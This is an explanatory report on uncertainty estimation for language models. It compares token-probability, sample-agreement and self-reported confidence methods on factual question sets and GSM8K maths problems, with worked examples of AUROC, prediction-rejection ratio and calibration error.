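# Uncertainty Estimation for Language Models on Factual Questions and Mathematical Problems

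## What the methods predict and how they are tested

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It will answer almost any question, and its wrong answers tend to read as smoothly as its right ones. Uncertainty estimation methods try to tell them apart by giving each answer an uncertainty score, which should be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. Many papers instead use a confidence score, which should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right.

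*A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses the score to decide whether to show the user the model's answer. The system compares the score with a threshold, and if the uncertainty is too high, it replies "I do not know" instead. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) mentions another option, passing doubtful cases to a person. A stricter threshold stops more wrong answers but also discards more right ones, so the best threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be.

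*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that score a particular answer from methods that score the question itself. A question-level score is the same for every answer the model might give, right or wrong. Experimenters often pair a question-level score with one chosen answer. Xia and colleagues, for example, use a low temperature to generate the answer they will grade (temperature controls how random the choice of each token is). They then draw 20 more answers at a high temperature and use these only to compute scores.

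### Four families of methods

The methods that need the least computation use probabilities that the model already produces. Before it writes each token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so each token in a finished answer has a probability. The product of these is the sequence probability, and a low value is treated as a sign of uncertainty. Some variants average over the tokens, so that long answers are not penalized for length alone, and others give more weight to the tokens that carry the answer. These methods need only one answer, but they require access to the probabilities, and some commercial services return only text. The sequence probability can also be low because the same answer can be worded in several ways. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) observe in *Semantic Uncertainty* that a model that divides its probability between "France's capital is Paris"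 and "Paris is France's capital" is not uncertain in any way that matters.

Sample agreement uses only the model's text output. The experimenter asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness switched on, and measures how far the answers agree, treating agreement as a sign of confidence and disagreement as a sign of guessing. The methods differ mainly in how they decide that two answers are the same. Some compare the strings, some count shared words, and some use an entailment model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another; semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, groups answers by meaning before it measures their spread. Every extra sample adds computing time because it requires another run of the model. A model that repeats the same wrong answer also looks confident, a limitation that Hobelsberger and colleagues acknowledge.

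Self-report methods ask the model how confident it is. The prompt may request an answer together with a number from 0 to 100, or a second prompt may request the number afterwards. A related method, P(True), shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is correct, and takes the probability of the token "True" as the confidence. Xia and colleagues group P(True) with the token-probability methods because it uses a token's probability, while Kang and colleagues count it as self-checking. This report groups it with the self-reports because it measures the probability of a verdict on the answer, not of the answer's own wording.

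To build a trained detector, the experimenter collects answers, grades them, and trains a second model to predict the grade. Its input may be the text of the answer, the token probabilities, or the hidden states, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes internally before producing each token. An early example is the "verifier" in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by whether it reached the correct final answer, and trained a language model to output the probability that a solution was correct. They then used that probability to pick the best of 100 candidate solutions, whereas an uncertainty method would use the same kind of probability to reject a bad one. Detectors need labels, which cost money. Kuhn and colleagues add that detectors seem unreliable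 on questions unlike those in their training set.

Some methods do not fit into a single family. CoCoA, one of the methods Hobelsberger and colleagues test, multiplies an uncertainty score based on sequence probability by the average dissimilarity between the answer and a set of further samples. A few methods use hidden states without any training. Kang and colleagues therefore classify methods along four axes: the idea behind the score, the number of samples, the access to the model, and the need for training.

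### Four sets of questions

Testing whether a score works requires questions with known answers. Papers on this topic repeatedly use four collections of such questions, and the form of a correct answer differs in each.

| Dataset | Example question | Correct answer | What the grader checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Which 1961 war film took its inspiration from the Allied campaign in the Dodecanese islands? | The Guns of Navarone | The name, or an accepted alias |
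| SciQ | What is the least dangerous radioactive decay? | alpha decay | The phrase, or the matching option |
| GSM8K | Beth bakes 4 batches of 2 dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person get? | 6 | The final number |
| MMLU | How many entries does the list of whole numbers from 25 to 100 have? Options: (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22, (D) 23 | B | The letter |

*TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) contains 95,956 questions from 14 quiz websites. About 93% of the answers are titles of Wikipedia articles, and for these the grader also accepts the alternative names that Wikipedia lists, but such lists omit some valid answers. When Joshi and colleagues checked 100 answers that their grader had marked wrong, they found 3 that were valid but missing from the key and 12 that were partly right, such as "Napoleonic" for "Napoleonic Wars". Researchers disagree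 about how graders should treat such cases, and the choice affects the comparison between methods.

*Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions* (Welbl, Liu and Gardner, 2017) describes SciQ, a set of 13,679 questions that paid online workers wrote about passages from science textbooks, with answers of at most three words. Other workers then added three wrong options to each question, helped by a model trained to suggest plausible ones. The radioactivity question offers alpha, beta, gamma and zeta decay. Zeta decay does not exist, so a model that sees the options can narrow down the answer by elimination.

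Cobbe and colleagues created GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one problem, Beth's four batches make 8 dozen cookies, or 96, and dividing 96 by 16 gives the answer, 6. Only the final answer is graded, so a solution can pass despite faulty steps, or fail because of one multiplication error in an otherwise correct plan. The answer key contains a few mistakes. In a final check, contractors who solved the problems afresh still disagreed on about 1.7% of them.

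MMLU has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from anatomy to professional law, many of them taken from practice exams. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) ends each prompt with the word "Answer:" and compares the probabilities the model gives to the tokens A, B, C and D. The most probable letter is taken as the model's answer, and its probability serves as a confidence score. The question about the list from 25 to 100 is a small mathematical problem, but its correct answer is a single letter, just as it is for a question about anatomy. MMLU therefore includes both factual questions and mathematics, and its results need to be interpreted with the subject in mind.

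Experimenters can change these formats. Welbl and colleagues released SciQ in two versions, one with answer options and one in which the system has to find the answer in a passage, but an experimenter can also ask the question alone. TriviaQA came with documents that contain the answers. Xia and colleagues leave out the documents, so the task tests memory instead of reading, but they keep the options in SciQ.

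Prompts for GSM8K differ in how they treat written reasoning, the intermediate steps before a model's final answer. Xia and colleagues include such steps in the examples in their prompt. Hobelsberger and colleagues ask for a short final answer and allow steps without requiring them. Cobbe and colleagues found that a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) solved 20.6% of the problems when trained to write out its steps, and 5.2% when trained to give only the answer. Dropping the steps changes which answers are wrong, and how many. It also shortens the text that a token-probability method scores from a paragraph to a number. A claim that a method "works on GSM8K" is therefore incomplete without a description of the prompt.

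### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve shows what fraction of wrong answers and what fraction of right answers a system would flag at each uncertainty threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose a method scores five answers as follows.

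| Answer | Uncertainty score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | wrong |
| B | 0.6 | right |
| C | 0.4 | wrong |
| D | 0.3 | right |
| E | 0.1 | right |

Pairing each of the two wrong answers with each of the three right ones gives six pairs. Answer A scores above B, D and E, which puts three pairs in the correct order. Answer C scores above D and E but below B, which adds two more. Five of the six pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A pair with equal scores would count as half.

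The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score by ten would leave it at 0.83. This makes it useful for comparing methods whose scores are on very different scales. The AUROC also doesn't depend on the share of wrong answers, but that share affects how reliable the result is. Xia and colleagues test on 1,000 SciQ questions, and their model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, gets about 95% of them right. Every AUROC they report for SciQ is therefore based on roughly 50 wrong answers, and a few unusual answers can shift it.

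The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) is closer to the way a system would use the score. It starts from a curve that shows the accuracy of the remaining answers as the system rejects more and more of the uncertain ones. Kang and colleagues define it as

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

where each A is the area under such a curve: for the method's own score, for rejection at random, and for a perfect score that rejects every wrong answer first. With the five answers above, accuracy is 0.60 when the system keeps everything and 0.75 when it rejects A. It falls to 0.67 when B goes as well, since B was right, and rises to 1.00 once C has gone, where it stays when only E remains. The average of these five values, a simple stand-in for the area, is 0.80. A perfect score would average 0.87, and random rejection would stay at 0.60.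 The PRR is 0.20 divided by 0.27, or about 0.75.

Kang and colleagues give the range of the PRR as 0 to 1, but it is negative when an uncertainty score does worse than random rejection. In their own GSM8K experiment with a Llama 3 model, one method based on the model's attention weights, which govern how much each token draws on earlier ones, has a PRR of −0.024. Xia and colleagues report the area under the accuracy-rejection curve without subtracting the random baseline, so the result depends heavily on how accurate the model is. On a dataset where the model is right 95% of the time, random scores would give an area of about 0.95. These areas can therefore be used to compare methods on one dataset, but they are of little use for comparisons across datasets.

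### Calibration

A ranking does not tell a user how likely an answer is to be right. For that the confidence has to be calibrated: of all the answers to which the method assigns 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The standard measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The experimenter sorts the answers into bins by confidence, ten equal bins in the study by Hobelsberger and colleagues, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there:

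$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here n is the total number of answers and n_b is the number in bin b, so bins with more answers get more weight. A perfect score is zero.

Confidence scores can rank answers well without being well calibrated, and the reverse. For example, four answers might have confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.92, with the first two right and the last two wrong. Both right answers rank above both wrong ones, so the AUROC is 1.0. But all four fall into the top bin, where the average confidence is 0.96 and the accuracy is 0.50, so the ECE is 0.46. A user who took these confidences at face value would trust all four answers, although a threshold of 0.97 would separate the right ones from the wrong ones. If all four answers had a confidence of 0.50 instead, the ECE would be zero, since half of them are right,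 but the AUROC would be 0.5, because the score would no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Hobelsberger and colleagues found a milder case of this in practice. On TriviaQA, with a small Llama 3.2 model, CoCoA had a higher AUROC than sample agreement (0.841 against 0.793) but also a higher expected calibration error, or ECE (0.167 against 0.134). The comparison is loose because the two methods scored different sets of answers, one 61% correct and the other 51%. Also, neither score was originally a probability of being correct. Sample agreement is an average similarity between texts. For CoCoA, they rescaled the raw values to the range from 0 to 1, using the lowest and nearly the highest value in the test set as end points, so its ECE partly reflects the rescaling.

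If graded answers are available, an experimenter can fit a curve that converts raw scores into calibrated probabilities. Kang and colleagues list several such techniques. A conversion that preserves the order of the scores repairs calibration but does not change the AUROC. Poor ranking is therefore the more serious fault, because such a conversion cannot fix it.

In early tests on MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues compared GPT-3's average confidence in each subject with its accuracy. The model's unconverted probabilities were off by up to 24 percentage points when the prompt contained no worked examples, and by up to 14 when it did. In one case, GPT-3 was asked how many chromosomes a human body cell contains and chose 23, the number of pairs, instead of 46, with 97.5% confidence. The gaps by subject are better evidence of poor calibration than this single error, which proves nothing by itself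 because even a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong, on average, once in every forty answers at that confidence.

### Model uncertainty and data uncertainty

A high uncertainty score can have two causes. Model uncertainty (also called epistemic) comes from what the model does not know, and more or better training could reduce it. It is like a guest's uncertainty about which kitchen drawer holds the scissors, which the guest can resolve by opening a few drawers. Data uncertainty (also called aleatoric) arises when a question is ambiguous or has several correct answers, so it remains even for a perfect model. For example, ten guests asked to name a fruit may give ten different answers without any of them lacking knowledge.

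The distinction between data uncertainty and model uncertainty can be expressed using entropy, which measures how widely probability spreads over the possible outcomes. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and one bit when two are equally likely. Imagine many versions of a model that all fit the training data equally well. In the standard decomposition, set out by Kang and colleagues, the total entropy is calculated from the pooled predictions of all the versions. Data uncertainty is the average entropy within each version, and model uncertainty is the rest of the total. Suppose a question has two candidate answers. If half the versions are sure of the first answer and half are sure of the second, the total entropy is one bit, and all of it is model uncertainty because the versions disagree. If every version gives each answer a probability of one half, the total is still one bit, but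 all of it is data uncertainty.

Researchers rarely have many versions of a large model. Kuhn and colleagues say model uncertainty is hard to estimate for models that large, and they sample answers from a single model instead. The samples show how much the answers vary, but that alone is not enough to tell which condition caused the variation.

The tests reward an uncertainty score for predicting errors. Kang and colleagues conclude that grading by correctness is in effect a test of model uncertainty. A method that gives "name a fruit" a high score has detected real uncertainty, since many answers are valid, but if the model replies "apple", the answer is correct and the high score lowers the AUROC.

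Xia and colleagues apply the distinction to datasets, attributing little data uncertainty to multiple-choice questions, more to TriviaQA, where one answer can be worded in several ways, and most to GSM8K, where the reasoning steps vary as well. Elsewhere in the same survey, they criticize existing datasets for having low data uncertainty because the questions are unambiguous. These claims are consistent only if "data uncertainty" covers both variety in the text and variety in the correct answer. For example, the problem about Beth's cookies has many correct worked solutions, but they all give the answer 6.

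## How the same methods score on factual questions and on maths problems

In *MAQA*, Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024) tested the same uncertainty methods on factual questions and maths problems. One score, based on token probabilities, did better on the factual questions, with an average AUROC of 0.749 against 0.631 on maths, while another, based on sample agreement, did better on maths, with 0.927 against 0.810. These tests used 1,288 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K. All of them have a single correct answer, although the paper mainly studies questions with several.

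The token-probability score is the entropy of the first token of the answer, calculated from the probabilities $p_i$ of all the tokens the model could write at that point:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

On GSM8K, the model writes its reasoning before its answer, so the score measures its confidence in the final number given that reasoning.

The model answers each question five times, and the agreement score is the share of the ten possible pairs of answers that match. If the five answers to the problem about Beth's cookies were 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8, three pairs of sixes and one pair of eights would match, giving a score of 0.4. Five samples allow only seven scores (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 1), so many right and wrong answers get the same score. An AUROC of 0.927 is high for such a coarse scale.

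The entropy average covers six models whose token probabilities are available, while the agreement average covers five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Three small models appear in both sets: Llama 3 8B, Qwen1.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Across these three, the average entropy score falls from 0.739 on the factual questions to 0.682 on maths, about half the drop in the six-model average, while the agreement score rises from 0.816 to 0.939. Most of the three-model drop in entropy score comes from Llama, and Qwen's score rises slightly, from 0.718 to 0.742.

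Much of the difference comes from the larger models. On GSM8K, the entropy score was 0.742 with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model but only 0.572 with the 72-billion-parameter one. It was also lower for Llama 3 70B than for Llama 3 8B, and lower for Mixtral 8x7B than for the smaller Mistral 7B. This pattern did not appear on the factual questions.

Yang and colleagues asked for written reasoning on GSM8K but not on Natural Questions, because accuracy on the reasoning tasks dropped sharply without it. The comparison between the two datasets therefore involves a change of prompt as well as task. In a separate check with Llama 3 8B, asking for reasoning raised the probabilities of the answer tokens, so the prompt may partly explain the weaker entropy score on maths.

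### The results side by side

Two other experiments cover both kinds of question with different models and prompts. Hobelsberger and colleagues used Llama 3.2 3B, with about 500 questions per dataset for most methods and about 1,000 for a single self-report. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) compared 28 scores on two models not trained to follow instructions. It used five solved examples in each prompt and up to 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA and GSM8K, and reported the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) instead of the AUROC.

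| Experiment | Model | Prompt on GSM8K | Method | Measure | Factual questions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2024 | Average of 6 | Reasoning requested | First-token entropy | AUROC | 0.749 | 0.631 |
| Yang and colleagues, 2024 | Average of 5 | Reasoning requested | Agreement, 5 samples | AUROC | 0.810 | 0.927 |
| Yang and colleagues, 2024 | Average of 5 | Reasoning requested | Self-report | AUROC | 0.652 | 0.638 |
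| Hobelsberger and colleagues, October 2025 | Llama 3.2 3B | Short answer, reasoning optional | Sequence probability | AUROC | 0.841 | 0.838 |
| Hobelsberger and colleagues, October 2025 | Llama 3.2 3B | Short answer, reasoning optional | Self-report, 1 sample | AUROC | 0.700 | 0.548 |
| Hobelsberger and colleagues, October 2025 | Llama 3.2 3B | Short answer, reasoning optional | Self-report, 5 samples | AUROC | 0.690 | 0.736 |
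| Hobelsberger and colleagues, October 2025 | Llama 3.2 3B | Short answer, reasoning optional | CoCoA | AUROC | 0.841 | 0.786 |
| Vashurin and colleagues, March 2025 | Mistral 7B v0.2 | Five solved examples | Sequence probability | PRR | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Vashurin and colleagues, March 2025 | Stable LM 2 12B | Five solved examples | Sequence probability | PRR | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Vashurin and colleagues, March 2025 | Mistral 7B v0.2 | Five solved examples | Semantic entropy | PRR | 0.58 | 0.48 |
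| Vashurin and colleagues, March 2025 | Stable LM 2 12B | Five solved examples | Semantic entropy | PRR | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Vashurin and colleagues, March 2025 | Mistral 7B v0.2 | Five solved examples | Mahalanobis distance | PRR | −0.14 | 0.38 |
| Vashurin and colleagues, March 2025 | Stable LM 2 12B | Five solved examples | Mahalanobis distance | PRR | −0.14 | 0.29 |

The rows for Yang and colleagues use factual questions from Natural Questions, and all the other rows use TriviaQA. AUROC and PRR are on different scales, so their figures can't be compared with each other. The models all date from 2023 or 2024 and are much weaker than current ones.

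Some scores are lower on maths problems than on factual questions, some are almost the same and some are higher. For the same method, the direction of the change can differ between two prompts or two models.

The LM-Polygraph results come closest to showing a general drop. Of the 28 scores, 20 reached a PRR of at least 0.4 on TriviaQA, and all 20 were lower on GSM8K, with both models. The size of the drop varied widely. With Mistral, the PRR for the entropy of whole sampled sequences fell only from 0.52 to 0.49, while that for the degree matrix, a measure of pairwise agreement, fell from 0.67 to 0.34. Some of the difference between the two datasets could come from the grading, since GSM8K answers were graded as right or wrong, while on TriviaQA another model graded each answer on how well it supported the one in the key.

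Mahalanobis distance, by contrast, did better on GSM8K than on TriviaQA. It measures how far the hidden state of a new answer lies from the centre of a bell-shaped distribution fitted to the hidden states from a set of training examples. On TriviaQA it was worse than rejecting answers at random. On GSM8K it was clearly better than random with both models, though still behind sequence probability. Ranking answers by both distance and token probabilities gave the highest PRR on GSM8K with Stable LM, at 0.50.

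### Sequence probability

With Llama 3.2, sequence probability worked about equally well on TriviaQA and GSM8K. The AUROCs differed by 0.003, well within the sampling error of around 0.02 for about 155 wrong and 345 right answers. But Vashurin and colleagues found a clear drop with both of their models.

Output length is a likely reason. Hobelsberger and colleagues asked for a short final answer. In LM-Polygraph, the reference answers average 4.3 tokens on TriviaQA and 128.6 on GSM8K, where they include the working. The sequence probability on GSM8K is therefore a product of many more token probabilities, most of which reflect the wording of the solution.

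Vashurin and colleagues also grouped the outputs from all their question-answering, translation and summarization tasks by length. The PRR of sequence probability was 0.71 for outputs of one or two characters and 0.26 for those of more than 210. Between the same two groups, the PRR of the degree matrix barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.63. These results are consistent with an effect of length, but they don't separate it from the effect of task, because the shortest outputs are largely multiple-choice letters, while the longest include worked solutions and summaries.

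On GSM8K, averaging over the tokens to offset length raised the PRR from 0.35 to 0.43 with Stable LM but lowered it from 0.47 to 0.31 with Mistral. On TriviaQA, it made almost no difference with either model.

Claim-conditioned probability had the best score on GSM8K with Mistral, at 0.53. At each position, this method uses an entailment model to check which of the other tokens the language model could have written would preserve the meaning, so probability given to a synonym doesn't count as uncertainty. With Stable LM it scored only 0.42 on GSM8K, although it scored 0.61 on TriviaQA with both models.

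### Sample agreement and CoCoA

Agreement scored higher on maths than on factual questions for all five models that Yang and colleagues tested. The gain was smallest for Llama 3 8B, from 0.875 to 0.926, and largest for Mistral 7B, from 0.758 to 0.946. In LM-Polygraph, by contrast, the agreement scores were lower on maths.

The two experiments probably compared different things. Yang and colleagues counted two answers as the same only if they matched exactly. Worked solutions several sentences long almost never match word for word, so the high figure Yang and colleagues report on GSM8K only makes sense if they compared the final numbers. The LM-Polygraph scores measure the similarity of whole outputs, but solutions with different wording can reach the same number, and solutions with nearly the same wording can reach different ones.

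Exact matching may also have lowered the result on factual questions. If a model answers "Simon Cowell" once and "Cowell" the next time, exact matching counts these as different answers, whereas a numerical answer such as 18 is nearly always written the same way.

In LM-Polygraph too, the choice of similarity measure changed the order of the methods. With Stable LM on TriviaQA, the degree matrix, which used an entailment model here, scored 0.63, and a simple measure of word overlap scored 0.59. On GSM8K, word overlap scored much higher than the degree matrix, 0.42 to 0.27.

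In the version of CoCoA that Hobelsberger and colleagues used, the uncertainty of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is

$$U(y) = -\log P(y \mid x) \times \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl(1 - s(y, y_i)\bigr)$$

where $P(y \mid x)$ is the sequence probability, $y_1$ to $y_M$ are further samples (ten in their experiment), and $s$ is the similarity between two answers according to an entailment model, from 0 to 1. Take an answer with a sequence probability of 0.2, whose negative natural logarithm is 1.61. If its average dissimilarity to the samples is 0.1, the uncertainty is 0.16, and if the dissimilarity is 0.8, the uncertainty is 1.29.

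The two parts are multiplied, so a value near zero in either one makes the whole score small. This helps when the probability is low only because the model could have phrased the answer in many ways, since the samples will still agree in meaning. But it is harmful when the model repeats a mistake, or when the entailment model classifies two different numbers as equivalent.

On TriviaQA, CoCoA and sequence probability both had an AUROC of 0.841. On GSM8K, CoCoA had 0.786 and sequence probability 0.838, so adding agreement made the ranking worse. Agreement had an excellent result in *MAQA*, and the difference may come from how it was measured. *MAQA* used exact match, while CoCoA used an entailment model trained on pairs of ordinary sentences, which handles numbers very differently. Hobelsberger and colleagues did not report agreement alone on GSM8K, so this explanation is untested. CoCoA's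 drop between the two datasets is also only about twice its sampling error.

CoCoA was still useful on maths despite its weaker ranking. Its expected calibration error on GSM8K was 0.081, the lowest of the methods tested. Keeping only the answers with a CoCoA confidence above 0.8 raised accuracy from 68% to 89% on GSM8K and from 61% to 87% on TriviaQA. Fewer answers passed this threshold on GSM8K (39%) than on TriviaQA (53%).

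### Self-reported confidence

The largest drop in the table's AUROC rows is for a single self-report from Llama 3.2, which fell from 0.700 on TriviaQA to 0.548 on GSM8K. On GSM8K the model's average stated confidence was 98.8%, but only 65% of its answers were right. When nearly every answer gets a score close to 100%, the scores can barely rank the answers. On TriviaQA the average confidence was 68% and the accuracy 50%, which is still overconfident but leaves more room for the scores to vary.

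Hobelsberger and colleagues also collected five answers to each question, each with a reported confidence. They divided the total confidence of the samples that gave the majority answer by the total confidence of all five. This raised the AUROC on GSM8K to 0.736 when they ran the model five separate times, and to 0.775 when they requested five answers in a single run. On TriviaQA, neither version beat the single report.

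The stated confidences contribute little to the improvement on GSM8K. If all five samples report 99% and three of them give the same answer, the combined score is 3 × 99 divided by 5 × 99, or 0.6, which is the share of samples in the majority. With confidences this uniform, the combined self-report is effectively a measure of agreement. Its better result on maths therefore supports the finding in *MAQA* that agreement between final answers is a good sign of correctness there. The comparison with the single report is not exact, because the combined score applies to the majority answer, which was right more often (75% to 78% of the time).

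Yang and colleagues found that the average score for self-reports barely changed, from 0.652 on factual questions to 0.638 on maths, but some models' scores changed much more, in both directions. Llama 3 8B fell from 0.717 to 0.610, while Qwen1.5 7B rose from 0.564 to 0.694. GPT-4 rose slightly, from 0.693 to 0.722. The steep fall with Llama 3.2 therefore cannot be assumed for other models.

P(True) performed poorly across tasks in LM-Polygraph. With Stable LM, its PRR was 0.13 on TriviaQA and 0.29 on GSM8K. With Mistral, it was −0.12 and 0.00. Vashurin and colleagues suggest that models of this size may be too small to detect gaps in their own knowledge.

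### Differences among non-maths questions

Several methods did worse on yes/no questions than on maths. *MAQA* reports results on StrategyQA, whose questions take several steps of everyday reasoning, such as whether someone with dermatitis could be a hand model. Agreement's score averaged 0.645 there, compared with 0.927 on GSM8K. The prompts for both asked for written reasoning, so that alone can't explain why agreement works so well on GSM8K. The number of possible answers may matter more, since two blind guesses at a yes/no question agree half the time, while two faulty calculations can produce many different numbers.

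Hobelsberger and colleagues found a similar result on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions drawn from real queries. Sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.673 on BoolQ and 0.838 on GSM8K. Only the single self-report scored higher on BoolQ, with 0.646 compared to 0.548 on GSM8K.

The methods ranked differently again on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. With Stable LM, sequence probability had a higher PRR than semantic entropy on MMLU (0.52 against 0.22) but a lower one on GSM8K (0.35 against 0.40). Vashurin and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on TriviaQA and MMLU but not on GSM8K. With that model, an agreement score did better than a two-step self-report on TriviaQA (0.60 against 0.55) but worse on MMLU (0.31 against 0.39).

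Xia and colleagues tested one model, Llama 3.1 8B, on GSM8K and four sets of factual questions, and another model judged whether each answer matched the key. One of the factual sets was TruthfulQA, whose questions people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. In this test, the TruthfulQA questions came with answer options. Another set was SimpleQA, which has short questions chosen to be hard for the leading models of 2024. The best and worst methods were as follows.

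| Dataset | Form of the question | Best ranking | Worst ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Multiple choice | Two-step self-report | Average token probability, near chance |
| SciQ | Multiple choice | Most other methods close together | Average token probability, near chance |
| TriviaQA | Open | Agreement by entailment | Two-step self-report and average token probability |
| GSM8K | Open, with reasoning | Agreement by entailment and semantic entropy | A hidden-state method, below chance |
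| SimpleQA | Open | Two-step self-report and P(True) | Agreement by entailment and semantic entropy among the weak methods |

The same methods score best on TriviaQA, which tests memory, and GSM8K, which tests arithmetic. On GSM8K, the 20% of answers with the highest confidence under agreement by entailment and semantic entropy were all correct. Xia and colleagues attribute the success of these methods on both datasets to the entailment model, which discounts differences in wording.

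INSIDE, the hidden-state method that did worse than chance on GSM8K, measures how widely the model's internal representations of several sampled answers spread out. These representations may well spread out when the worked solutions differ, even if the final answers agree. That could explain the poor result, but the experiment did not test it.

Xia and colleagues' results also conflict with LM-Polygraph's on TriviaQA. Averaged token probability was among the weakest methods for Xia and colleagues, but in LM-Polygraph its PRR with Mistral was 0.64, close to the best score of 0.67. Xia and colleagues addressed the model as an assistant and told it to answer as briefly as possible, while the LM-Polygraph models continued a list of solved examples. Either the model or the prompt could explain the conflict.

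The contrast between TriviaQA and SimpleQA is sharper still, because both sets ask for short facts and the model and basic prompt were the same. Agreement by entailment had the best ranking on TriviaQA but a notably poor one on SimpleQA, where rejecting the answers it marked as uncertain did not improve accuracy. Xia and colleagues conclude that such methods fail when model uncertainty is too great. This is plausible, since a model that guesses at almost every question will produce scattered samples almost every time, and the few questions it can answer will be hard to pick out.

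## Token probabilities in short answers and in worked solutions

Sequence probability ranked answers about as well on GSM8K as on TriviaQA when the model gave short answers, but worse when it wrote out full solutions. In a full solution, one doubtful step barely changes a token-probability score averaged over a hundred or more tokens. The model also assigns a probability close to 1 to the answer its written steps lead to, even if one of those steps is wrong.

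### Three scores and the tokens they use

Suppose a model answers a question $x$ with a text $y$ of $L$ tokens. The sequence probability multiplies the probabilities of the tokens, each one given the question and the tokens before it:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

Every factor is at most 1, so extra tokens can only lower the product. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging the logarithms over the length of the text:

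$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)\right)$$

The inverse of perplexity, 1/PPL, is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. It is easier to interpret because it ranges from 0 to 1, like a probability.

Both formulas use only the probabilities of the tokens that the model actually wrote. Mean token entropy uses the probability of every token $v$ in the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$ at each position:

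$$\bar{H}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[-\sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} P(v \mid y_{<l}, x)\,\log P(v \mid y_{<l}, x)\right]$$

If the model writes a token with probability 0.5, the first two scores are the same whether the remaining probability is all on one other token or split equally among fifty. But the entropy at that position is 0.69 in the first case and 2.65 in the second.

The formulas do not specify which tokens count as the answer. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, calculate all three over the final answer alone, even when the model reasons first. The LM-Polygraph experiments scored the whole output on GSM8K, including the working, and Yang and colleagues used only the first token of the final answer. Two "token probability" results on the same maths problems may therefore be calculated over different parts of the output.

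### How length dilutes a doubtful token

The table below compares short and long outputs in which one token has a probability of 0.5 and every other token has a probability of 0.99. Entropy is calculated with all the remaining probability at each position assigned to a single alternative token.

| Output | Sequence probability | Geometric mean | Mean token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-token answer, all sure | 0.980 | 0.990 | 0.056 |
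| 2-token answer, one doubtful token | 0.495 | 0.704 | 0.375 |
| 120-token solution, all sure | 0.299 | 0.990 | 0.056 |
| 120-token solution, one doubtful token | 0.151 | 0.984 | 0.061 |
| 300-token solution, all sure | 0.049 | 0.990 | 0.056 |

In the two-token answer, the doubtful token lowers the geometric mean from 0.99 to 0.70. In the 120-token solution, the mean falls only from 0.990 to 0.984, a difference that ordinary variation in wording could easily hide. The doubtful token also affects the mean entropy less in the longer solution, even though it may be the number on which the whole solution depends.

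Sequence probability doesn't have this problem when the outputs are equally long, because one token with probability 0.5 halves the product at any length. But solutions differ in length, and 68 additional tokens at 0.99 also cut the product by about half. The confident 300-token solution therefore has a lower sequence probability (0.049) than the 120-token solution with the doubtful token (0.151).

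*Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) tested the effect of answer length by having six models answer the same questions twice, once with a short phrase and once with a full sentence. The questions came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SVAMP, a set of elementary maths problems. Llama 3.1 70B graded the answers. The AUROC of sequence probability, averaged over the six models, was as follows.

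| Dataset | Short phrase | Full sentence |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Natural Questions | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| SVAMP | 0.76 | 0.63 |

Answering in full sentences rather than short phrases lowered the score on both factual questions and maths problems. With short phrases, the maths problems had the highest score of the three. This is better evidence that answer format affects the score than a comparison between TriviaQA and GSM8K, where the task also changes. The evidence is still imperfect, because a model may get different questions right in the two formats and answer length can bias the grading.

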